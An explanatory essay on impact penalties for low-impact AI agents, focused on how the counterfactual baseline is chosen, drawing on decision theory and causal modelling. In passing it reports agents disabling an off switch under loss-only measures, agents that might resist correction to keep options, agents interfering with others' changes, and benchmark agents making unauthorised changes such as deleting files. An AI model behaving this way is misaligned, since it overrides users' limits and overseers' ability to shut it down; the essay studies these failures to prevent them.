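# Choosing the counterfactual baseline in impact measures for low-impact AI agents

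## What is an impact penalty, and why does it need a baseline?

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It is meant to keep the agent from doing incidental damage while pursuing its goal, without the designer having to foresee and forbid each kind of damage. Measuring change requires a state to compare against, which researchers call the *baseline*. Suppose a cleaning robot moves a chair that somebody was about to move the same way. The room differs from how it was an hour ago, but it may not differ from how it would have been without the robot. A good part of the difficulty with impact penalties comes from choosing the baseline.

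Most of the work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. At each time step the world is in some *state*, a full description of the world that includes the agent's own position. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule the designer wrote. A *policy* is the agent's way of picking an action in each state. One of the available actions is the *no-op*, which counts as doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.

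### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the agent's reward depends only on speed, it breaks the vase. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the designer wants a single rule that makes the agent take a slightly longer path around the vase and still lets it break the eggs.

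Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, doubt that subtracting reward for broken vases is enough, because the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such thing. An objective that mentions only the box the robot must move gives no weight to anything else, so any amount of damage is worth doing if it saves a second. A flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would be too strict, because it would rule out the omelette, however large the reward for it.

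Present-day software agents have the same problem. The benchmark study *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem because it includes ambiguous requests, for which any change counted as a violation and the goal automatically counted as met. On unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls this pattern "harmful success", in which the agent finishes the job but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way.

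The office-task benchmark detects such changes by checking each one against a written list of permitted changes, which is feasible for a calendar. An impact penalty is meant to work without such a list.

### The penalised reward

In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at every time step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The first term, $r$, is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually results, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline for the same moment. The *deviation measure* $d$ measures the difference between the two, and the scaling factor $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference.

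A small example shows how $\beta$ affects the agent's choice of route. As in one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, the agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every move, and the episode ends at the goal. Suppose the way through the vase takes three moves and the way round takes five. The baseline is the room's starting state, and a very crude deviation measure is 1 at each step on which the vase is broken but is whole in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. The vase breaks on the second move, so the penalty applies on the second and third moves. The short route then earns 47 − 2β and the long route earns 45, which makes them equal at β = 1. With β at 0.3 the short route earns more, 46.4 to 45, and with β at 3 it earns less, 41 to 45.

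The same calculation applies to the omelette task, where the agent makes three moves, breaks an egg on the second, and earns 50 for the finished dish. The total is again 47 − 2β, but the alternative is now to stand still and earn nothing, so the agent cooks as long as β is below 23.5. Any β between 1 and 23.5 produces both of the behaviours the designer wanted.

Outside toy cases, the designer doesn't know where that window begins and ends. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever scored best on a performance measure that encoded the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but it requires someone to already know the right behaviour. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn about the usual practice of starting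 with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. With a fixed step size, the designer can skip the good range and go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

### Two deviation measures

Serious proposals replace the broken-vase count with a measure that makes no mention of vases. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at which states the agent can still get to:

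$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';\, x) - R(s;\, x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(s; x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. In the simplest version, which is undiscounted and assumes a predictable world, $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can ever get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version, it shrinks as the number of steps from $s$ to $x$ grows. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline.

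A room with $n$ places for the agent to stand and one vase, either whole or broken, has $2n$ states. The agent can reach all of them while the vase is whole, but only the $n$ broken-vase states once it breaks, so the undiscounted deviation is ½. With two vases, the deviation is ½ if one breaks and ¾ if both do. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that grows with the damage, because the simpler alternative, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether one vase is broken or a hundred. Their measure does grow, but in this example each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the hundredth adds almost nothing. They suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

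The other measure is *attainable utility*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation it is

$$d_{AU}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains auxiliary reward functions (goals other than the task). The value $V_r(s)$ is the most reward the agent could get from state $s$ if it pursued goal $r$ from then on. The measure is therefore the average amount by which the agent's ability to achieve other goals has gone up or down. Breaking a vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, so the measure can detect the loss even when the goals are picked at random. In Turner and colleagues' small grid environments, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect that nobody had described to it.

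Penalizing an agent for becoming *more* able to do things discourages it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead the designers to switch the agent off, hiding from them raises its ability to achieve almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize hiding. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support this. When the baseline was a world without the agent's actions, agents trained with the loss-only versions of both measures disabled an off switch, while agents trained with the versions that count changes in both directions left it alone. The drawback is that these versions also penalize the agent for improvements.

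Turner and colleagues' own version divides the penalty by the agent's total ability at the auxiliary goals. In their environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and its ability at every auxiliary goal then falls to zero. The scaled penalty is therefore 1, and a task reward of 1 becomes 1 − λ, where λ corresponds to β. If a designer sets λ above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

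Neither formula determines $s'$, so a designer can use any baseline with either one. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three deviation measures and three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action.

How much the baseline matters depends on how the measure treats gains beyond it. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model a designer who reveals the true goal only after a delay. They prove that, in the meantime, the agent does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its average ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be the right one. They also rewrite the solution to resemble an impact penalty, with a term for the states that some reference policy would have reached. But that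 term only subtracts a quantity the agent cannot influence, so every reference policy leads to the same best behaviour. The agent is then rewarded for each new option it acquires, which they caution may be unwise because such an agent may prevent people from correcting it. The baseline matters in relative reachability because the maximum stops counting gains beyond it, and in attainable utility because the absolute value penalises them.

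### Why low impact looked easier, and "compared with what?"

People object to harm rather than to impact itself, but designers might penalise impact in the hope that it is simpler to specify. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of filtering the spam in an email account, which a very powerful AI could achieve by shutting down the internet. The designer can add conditions (kill nobody, imprison nobody, cause no loss of happiness or liberty), but the list has to grow with the AI's power. They propose instead subtracting a single penalty, $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is a weight. They bound $u$ but not $R$, so that success at the task can never offset unlimited change.

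The hope has some basis, since people who disagree about politics and morals would mostly agree that a cleaning robot should not break the vase and can ignore the air currents in the room. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are similar across very different tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also say that disruptions are probably bad on average, because the world already reflects human preferences to some degree. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, likewise say the attraction is that low impact is an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values.

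The idea that an impact penalty can work without specifying which changes matter has held up only in part. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may well choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless gas. No scaling factor fixes this, so the deviation measure has to include some notion of which changes matter. The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from a different problem. An agent penalized for all effects on the world has reason to stop other people from having any. If the agent is instead excused for what others do, it has reason to get them to act for it. Its author took this as strong evidence that "impact" might have no simple core.

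That second difficulty concerns the comparison. Naiff and Goel list a "default world" as the first thing an agent needs to judge its own impact, before a way of measuring it. Even a theory that scores outcomes directly by human preferences needs such a reference. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the boundary between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below that boundary.

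The choice of baseline changes the penalty if the robot shares the room with a cat that will knock the vase over on the second step whatever the robot does. If the baseline is the room's starting state, the robot incurs a penalty of β on every step after the crash, whichever route it takes, and could avoid this only by stopping the cat. If the baseline is the room as it would be with the robot idle, the penalty is zero, and the short route wins 47 to 45 at every value of β, even if the robot smashes the vase itself. The deviation measure and the environment are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the baseline.

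An idle robot seems the more sensible reference, but "the room with the robot idle" could describe several different situations. The vase's owner, seeing the robot stand still, might fetch the box herself and break the vase on the way. A second robot might be waiting to take over the job. Or the robot might be idle because nobody ever switched it on, in which case the whole morning went differently. The designer therefore has to decide which facts may differ in the world where the agent does not act. The size of the penalty can depend on whether only the robot's action and its consequences change, or other facts as well.

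## What is the difference between a narrow and a wide counterfactual?

A *narrow counterfactual* changes the agent's action and whatever depends on it, and holds every other fact fixed. A *wide counterfactual* also changes facts that would differ in some fuller scenario, such as an earlier history in which the agent had no reason to act, or a world in which its backup stays off. People use both in everyday speech. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) imagines two people talking on top of a tall building with no safety net below. One says that if the other jumped, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net and he would live. Neither seems to have said anything false, since the first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net and the second holds fixed his own wish to live.

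### The cart and the corridor

Suppose that 100 equally weighted facts describe a hospital, and that the deviation measure is the share of them that differ between the actual world and the baseline. A manager's order makes a robot move a cart from the storeroom to the loading bay, which changes two facts: the storeroom is now empty and the bay is full. The same order makes the staff lock a corridor's ten doors, which changes ten more. The staff pay no attention to the robot.

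On the narrow reading, the robot waits, but the manager has still given the order and the staff still lock the corridor. The actual world differs from that baseline in two facts, so with the scaling factor β at 1, the penalty is 0.02. On a wide reading, a designer might also consider why the robot would be waiting. The natural explanation is that nobody gave the order, so the staff had no reason to lock the corridor. The baseline then has an open corridor as well as an unmoved cart, and the penalty is 0.12.

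Under the wide baseline, the robot can reduce its penalty from 0.12 to 0.02 by unlocking the doors, which leaves the cart as the only difference from the baseline. Under the narrow baseline, unlocking them raises the penalty from 0.02 to 0.12, because the doors would have been locked if the robot had waited. If unlocking the doors reduces the robot's reward by one point and the penalty applies once, at the end of the morning, then a robot with the wide baseline unlocks them whenever β is above 10. This is *interference*, in which an agent stops or reverses changes it did not cause in order to keep the world close to the baseline.

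The narrow reading restricts which facts may change, but a great many still can. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that learns enough physics to realise that all its possible actions influence every quark in its future light cone, which is everything a signal from the action could reach. A penalty that only counted the things influenced would then be the same for every action. The deviation measure must therefore account for how much each thing changes, for instance by adding up how far atoms move from where they would have been under some privileged null action.

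### Suspended causes, copies and predictions

A designer can widen a counterfactual by supposing a different history. They can also suspend other causes so that the agent's own contribution is visible.

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. But on the narrow reading, her throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses a definition of causation that counts Suzy's throw as a cause. Roughly, A is a cause of B if there is some true fact C such that, had A been false while C stayed true, B would have been false. Here C is the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit, the bottle survives. Billy's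 throw doesn't count as a cause in the same way, because C would have to be that Suzy's rock missed, which is false.

This counterfactual is wide even though C is true of the actual world. In the comparison world, Billy throws perfectly and his rock never lands. Suzy's holding back would not bring that about, so it has to be added. A second robot instructed to move the cart if the first one fails plays the same role as Billy. With that backup running, the narrow penalty is 0, and with the backup suspended it is 0.02.

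A counterfactual can also be widened by letting copies and predictions of the agent change along with its act. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor with a 99% record has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. If the counterfactual changes only the act, the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a variable for the person's *decision rule*, the policy that produces the act. If the counterfactual changes the rule, the prediction changes too, and taking one box is worth about $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

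When an agent faces an exact twin, changing its rule can mean two things. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish a physical change to the program as it runs on one machine, which leaves the twin alone, from a logical change to what the shared source code computes, which changes both. The agent in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes the logical change. It supposes that its decision function behaves differently, while an agent using causal decision theory supposes that its body behaves differently. If five robots run the same program and each moves a cart, the penalty for one robot is 0.02 when only its own act changes and 0.10 when the program's output changes in all five robots.

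### Closest worlds and a fixed past

Philosophers have mostly explained counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds. On the standard view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in all the closest worlds in which A does. David Lewis at first took "closest" to mean most similar in the everyday sense. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war, and never pressed it. "If he had pressed it, there would have been a war" is then true. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so everyday similarity makes the sentence false. An agent that chose its baseline this way would keep picking no-action worlds in which things happened to turn out as they actually did, so its penalty would be too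 low.

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) replaces everyday similarity between worlds with a ranked set of criteria. The most important is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature. The second is matching the actual world exactly across as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. The closest worlds therefore share our history until shortly before the supposed event, when a small violation, or "miracle", brings the event about. After that, they follow the laws again.

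Lewis borrows an example that shows what this rules out. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this reasoning from Jim's request to a different yesterday *back-tracking*. He accepts that some contexts make it correct, but thinks that people soon return to the ordinary way of talking, in which the quarrel happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. If the robot takes Jim's place and the order takes the place of the quarrel, the ordinary way of talking gives 0.02 and back-tracking gives 0.12.

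Lewis also considers a simpler method, which keeps the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, inserts the event with as little other change as possible, and lets the laws of nature run from there. The change has to begin before the event because a match lying still a foot from the striking surface can't reach it instantly. Even a narrow counterfactual therefore needs a few moments of altered history, enough for the robot's motor to stall.

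Lewis rejected the recipe as a general theory because it doesn't cover sentences like "if kangaroos had no tails", which concern no particular time, and because it rules out time travel by stipulation. Neither fault matters much for an agent that only considers what would have happened if it had acted differently at a given moment. Lewis wanted the fixed past to follow from his ranking without being stipulated. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that in many ordinary cases it doesn't, because of how irreversible physical processes behave. A designer who wants the past held fixed should therefore specify that explicitly.

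### Cutting arrows and conditioning

Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* describes a procedure for changing one variable without changing its causes. A causal model has an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the hospital example, one arrow runs from the order to the robot and another from the order to the corridor. To model the robot waiting, we use the *do-operator*, which replaces the equation that normally sets the robot's action with "the robot waits" and leaves the other equations alone. This cuts the arrow from the order to the robot. The order stays as it was, so the staff still lock the corridor.

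Ordinary conditioning cuts nothing. It keeps the cases in which the robot waits and throws away the rest. Let $x$ be the action, $y$ everything the action may affect, and $z$ everything else. Then

$$P(y, z \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x)$$

The two differ only in the last factor. Conditioning revises the probability of the past based on the action, while the do-operator leaves it unchanged. Choosing actions by conditioning therefore leads to mistakes. In Pearl's examples, patients would avoid the doctor to reduce the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to make storms less likely.

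The size of the difference can be illustrated with invented numbers for the hospital example. The manager gives the order on half of all mornings. The robot always waits without an order, and with one it still fails to move one time in ten because its battery is flat. Ten in eleven of the mornings on which the robot waits have no order, so conditioning on waiting gives an average deviation of about 0.11. The do-operator keeps the chance of an order at one half, which gives an average of 0.07. Neither calculation uses the fact that the manager did give the order this morning.

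The full procedure for counterfactuals does use the order. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) sets out the procedure's three steps before proposing an alternative. *Abduction* infers the background conditions from everything the agent has observed, *action* cuts the arrow and sets the new value, and *prediction* recomputes whatever lies downstream. The agent has observed the order, so the result is 0.02. Conditioning also gives 0.02 if the designer conditions on both the order and the robot's waiting. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same effect in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the person's choice gives no new information about the money because the person can already see it. Conditioning therefore widens a counterfactual only through facts that the designer has not also conditioned on.

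Pearl's surgery and Lewis's closest worlds are closely related. A method called imaging moves the probability of each world that the supposition excludes to the closest worlds that remain. Pearl proves that imaging gives the same answer as the do-operator if worlds with equal histories count as equally close, and equally close worlds receive probability in proportion to what they already had.

The do-operator requires a definite action, but "the robot does not move the cart" leaves open what the robot does instead. In an example from Pearl, taxi drivers in a town with three restaurants take passengers to the first on 80% of trips and to each of the others on 10%. If a passenger asks to avoid the first, scaling up the remaining probabilities gives a 50% chance of each of the other two. But if one driver in ten takes everybody to the third restaurant and the rest never go there, the passenger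 has a 90% chance of ending up at the second. Impact measures avoid this ambiguity by specifying one action, the no-op.

### Why statistics cannot settle it

A causal model specifies what affects what, as well as which things go together. Suppose someone guesses heads and a fair coin lands tails. If the guess had been tails, the coin would still have landed tails, because the guess doesn't affect it. The same situation can also be described with a variable X, which is true when the guess and the coin differ (the exclusive or, or XOR, of the two). X is true here, so if we change the guess to tails and hold X fixed, the coin lands heads.

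That is silly, but the joint distribution (the probability of each combination of guess and coin) doesn't rule it out, because X is statistically independent of the guess, just as the coin is. People hold the coin fixed because they know how coins work.

An agent that has learned only which events occur together is in the same position. Hospital records might show that the cart moves on exactly the days when the staff lock the corridor. These records are consistent with a single order causing both events. They are equally consistent with the staff locking the corridor because they see the cart go past. In that second case the narrow penalty is 0.12, since the corridor depends on the cart. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to make the robot wait on a morning when it has its order and see whether the staff still lock the corridor. MacDermott and colleagues note that conditioning needs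 only observations of similar agents, whereas estimating the effect of an intervention can require a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the actions and no predictor can foresee the assignment.

### Letting the past vary

In a deterministic model, an event can turn out differently only if the laws or the starting conditions differ. Lewis and Pearl change the laws, very locally. Von Kügelgen and colleagues keep the laws and change the starting conditions, which makes backtracking a method with rules of its own. Their example has three variables:

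$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z$$

Suppose $X = U_X$, $Y = X + U_Y$ and $Z = X + Y + U_Z$, where the $U$s are background conditions. If we observe $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, then $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. We want to know what $Z$ would have been if $Y$ had been 3. The do-operator sets $Y$ to 3 and leaves $X$ at 1, so $Z$ is 3. Backtracking requires an explanation for the higher $Y$. If $U_Y$ was higher, $Z$ is again 3. If $X$ was higher, it must have been 2, so $Z$ is 4. If each contributed half of the increase, $Z$ is 3.5, and other splits give infinitely many other answers.

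To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution that expresses how readily each background condition may vary. In this example the average answer is $3 + r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the variance allowed to $U_X$ divided by the variance allowed to $U_Y$. This equals the narrow answer at $r = 0$ and approaches 4 as $r$ grows. In the hospital example, either a flat battery or a missing order could explain why the robot waits, and the flat battery leaves the order unchanged. If the designer gives the missing order a weight of $p$, the expected penalty under backtracking is $0.02 + 0.10p$, which ranges from the narrow figure to the wide one. If the robot has no battery to fail and never disobeys, the missing order is the only explanation left.

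### What stays fixed when the agent has to choose

Determinism is also a problem for the narrow reading. If the past and the laws stay exactly the same, the action must stay the same too, which leaves no different action to suppose. Gallow argues that letting either one vary leads to bad choices. Suppose someone is certain that there are no miracles, meaning exceptions to the laws of nature. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is, while bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. They should clearly take *a*. But suppose they also believe that choosing differently would have required a miracle. If they take *a*, they must think *b* would have paid $11, and if they take *b*, they must think *a* would have paid nothing. Either way, they must conclude that *b* pays more, so causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, recommends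 *b*. A similar bet on the initial conditions of the universe creates the same problem for anyone who lets the past vary instead.

Gallow's own account holds fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence, including both the laws and the initial conditions. Had the person chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and the universe would have started in the same way. The account therefore gives up a rule of logic that most theories keep, which is that if Q would have been true and R would have been true, then whatever Q and R together entail would also have been true. Here the laws and the initial conditions together entail that the person chose as they actually did. So there need not be a single possible world in which everything that would have been true is true. A deviation measure that compares facts one at a time, like the one in the hospital, can work without such a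 world. Relative reachability needs a complete baseline state, although a robot's model is unlikely to be detailed enough to include the start of the universe.

Facts about the agent itself are harder for a designer to handle. *Action-guiding counterfactuals* (Pruss, 2026) describes Alice, who knows everything about human affairs and is incapable of lying. When asked whether there is poverty, she reasons that if she said there was none, there would be none, because she only says what is true. A world without poverty would be much better, so she says there is none, which is absurd. Pruss suggests that a counterfactual meant to guide action must hold fixed the "dependency hypotheses", the facts about how outcomes depend on what one does, and that these normally include present facts such as the existence of poverty.

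But Alice's honesty and knowledge seem to be among those facts too, and if all of them are kept, the supposition contradicts itself. Pruss considers a ranking that drops facts about the agent's character first, but finds it rather ad hoc. The ranking also doesn't help if someone asks Alice whether she can lie, because then every relevant fact is about her character.

A robot that always obeys is in Alice's position. If the manager gave the order and the robot obeys every order, the robot cannot have waited. Under the narrow reading, the robot waited because it disobeyed the order, while under the wide reading it still obeys every order and the manager never gave this one.

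### The juror and the spent conviction

An agent has usually observed a good deal about what it did, and the supposition has to deal with those observations too. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* illustrates the problem with a trial in which RM is accused of killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence mentions that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that this conviction is spent and that the jury must act as if RM had not been involved. The problem is what a juror should then suppose.

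A *causal* counterfactual cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to false. The juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, and now needs another explanation for it. A conspiracy to frame RM would explain it and would suggest that he is innocent, so the juror acquits him, which is not what the judge meant. The result also depends on the direction of causation. The counterfactual keeps RM's membership of the rival Montague gang fixed if membership led him into the brawl, but not if the brawl was his initiation.

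An *evidential* counterfactual is ordinary conditioning. It has the same difficulty with the remarks in court, and a similar one with the causes of the brawl. Suppose the jury has seen RM's Montague tattoo and knows that every Montague took part. If RM wasn't at the brawl, he isn't a Montague, and the jurors may have to conclude that someone tattooed him in his sleep.

A *closest world* counterfactual removes the awkward observations along with the brawl, so the journalist never spoke and RM has no tattoo. This requires a measure of distance between worlds, which the essay defers. The counterfactual also becomes less plausible if the juror is an old friend who watched RM plan the whole thing, because it would have to remove so much of what the friend remembers.

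For that juror, the essay proposes a *closest model* counterfactual, in which the juror reasons as someone who never knew RM would. Which model is closest depends on why the question is asked. Suppose a palaeontologist, who knows that the dinosaurs died out about 66 million years ago, has to imagine that it was 55 million. If the figure came from a television commentator, it may be enough to imagine a well-informed commentator. If the question is about a conspiracy among palaeontologists, the palaeontologist has to imagine being an outsider.

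The causal version goes wrong when the juror makes the cut but still treats the remarks in court as known. In the three-step procedure, the observations serve only to establish the background conditions. The prediction step then recomputes everything downstream of the brawl, including what the journalist says, so there is no need to suppose a conspiracy. An agent that measures its own impact could easily make the same mistake. The robot sees the cart in the loading bay. If it supposes that it waited but keeps that observation, it has to conclude that somebody else moved the cart, and the penalty is zero.

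### The case for each reading

The case for the narrow reading is that impact is about effects. The robot did not lock the corridor, and the corridor would have been locked if the robot had stood still, so a penalty for the lock does not reflect the consequences of the robot's choice and gives it a reason to interfere. The narrow reading also fits how people talk. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants backtracked more when asked about the causes of a supposed event, while most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. And once the causal model, the background conditions and the no-op are settled, the narrow reading gives a single answer. A wide reading also requires someone to choose an explanation for the agent's inaction, and in the hospital example that choice can multiply the penalty by six.

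One argument for the wide reading is that the narrow one can produce a peculiar world, in which a robot that always obeys receives an order and, for no reason, does nothing. Staff who noticed would call a technician. The baseline then includes a technician, a fault report and a late delivery, and the penalty counts their absence from the actual world as the robot's impact. In the wide reading, nobody gave the order, so an idle robot is normal and nobody reacts to it.

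The narrow reading can also miss the effect that a designer wants to penalise. Suppose two robots set out to break the same vase, and each would break it if the other held back. Each robot's penalty compares the actual world with one in which only that robot did nothing. The vase is broken in both worlds, so both penalties are zero.

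## Should the comparison be with a world where the agent was never switched on?

A world in which nobody switched the agent on is an obvious baseline, because an agent that never ran cannot have affected anything. But people have reasons for leaving a machine off, and those reasons can make that world differ from the real one in other ways. If the hospital's robot stayed in its crate all year, the hospital may have run out of money, which would change far more than the position of a cart. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building a small chance of failure into the agent's startup, so that it could be off purely by chance.

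Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, imagines a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI, which then acts in the world. The code travels down a wire, where a random event very occasionally erases it. The case where the disciple never existed can then be defined as the case where the code was erased. In the example, the master's goal is to produce paperclips, up to a limit of a thousand, and the disciple is loose in an open factory. The master incurs a penalty for the difference it expects the disciple to make, so it should prefer a disciple that makes the paperclips and then stops.

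Armstrong and Levinstein simplify this to a single AI that starts when a signal gets through a wire. The wire runs through something, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it doesn't. The penalty R in their formula U = u − μR measures how much the world given X differs from the world given ¬X. Naiff and Goel treat the world given ¬X as one version of the inaction baseline. In another version, the AI is on but does nothing from the start.

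### Measuring the gap between the two worlds

A complete description of a world would include whether the AI was running in it. Every completely described world therefore has probability zero either given X or given ¬X, and comparing such worlds one by one would show a total difference whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is *coarse-graining*. They choose millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and count worlds with the same values as the same. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, then

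$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Suppose the variables sort all possible futures into three groups, or cells. If the signal arrives, the cells have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the gas blocks it, they have probabilities of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. The differences are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, so R is 0.04. With μ at 10, the AI's utility falls by 0.4.

The list includes variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka because an AI would find it hard to gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure these variables, since the AI estimates R itself, and rough definitions are enough. "Shanghai's closing numbers" can mean the output of a particular wire, even in a world with no stock exchange. The designer must leave out anything tied directly to X. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be a variable, although the whole county's could be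 if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

The more variables there are, the more the maximum can understate the AI's effect. Suppose someone adds variables that split each of the three cells into 100 equally likely parts. R falls from 0.04 to 0.0004, although the AI has the same effect as before. With billions of variables, R could be tiny even if the two distributions hardly overlapped, unless the AI made one particular future very likely. Adding up the differences, as Armstrong suggested in 2012, avoids this because the total is 0.08 before and after the split. Armstrong and Levinstein say, however, that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. Taking the maximum across moments in time makes more sense. In the discussion below the 2012 post, Armstrong proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI could not seize the world and then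 put everything back before the comparison.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how important it is to know X. If the AI has a low impact, learning that it started should matter little. This version of R is the largest difference in expected utility between learning X and learning ¬X, across a large set of utility functions and a large set of facts about the world.

Another suggestion is to measure impact by how easily it could be detected. If no trace remains of somebody who lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had very little impact. The AI imagines an ideal reasoner examining data from, say, 50 years in the future. It estimates what share of the data the reasoner would need before the evidence was ten times as likely under X as under ¬X, or the reverse. As printed, this score rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse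 it before using it as a penalty.

### Why the block has to be random

All these measures use ordinary conditional probability, which Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote they chose for simplicity. They add that subjunctive or counterfactual suppositions might be better for someone interested in what X causes rather than what X is evidence for.

With a random block, the choice between conditioning and the do-operator makes little difference. In the hospital, conditioning on the robot's waiting made it more likely that nobody had given the order. Conditioning on ¬X doesn't change the probability of earlier events, because the state of the gas is unrelated to them. If $z$ stands for the facts that the signal cannot affect, then $P(z \mid \neg X) = P(z)$, which is the term the do-operator uses. The wire therefore replaces the broad question of what sort of world has no AI in it with a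 narrow question asked at an earlier point.

This works only if the baseline refers to the gas. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the makers find a serious fault and cancel the project the night before, and one chance in a million that the gas blocks the signal. If the AI is off, the odds are about a thousand to one that the makers cancelled. So a baseline conditioned on "the AI is off" would almost always include the fault, which conditioning on "the gas blocked the signal" avoids. The discussion of the 2012 post has a similar example, in which the value of X is decided by a politician who has promised to start the AI, so if the AI doesn't start, perhaps the politician has a brain tumour.

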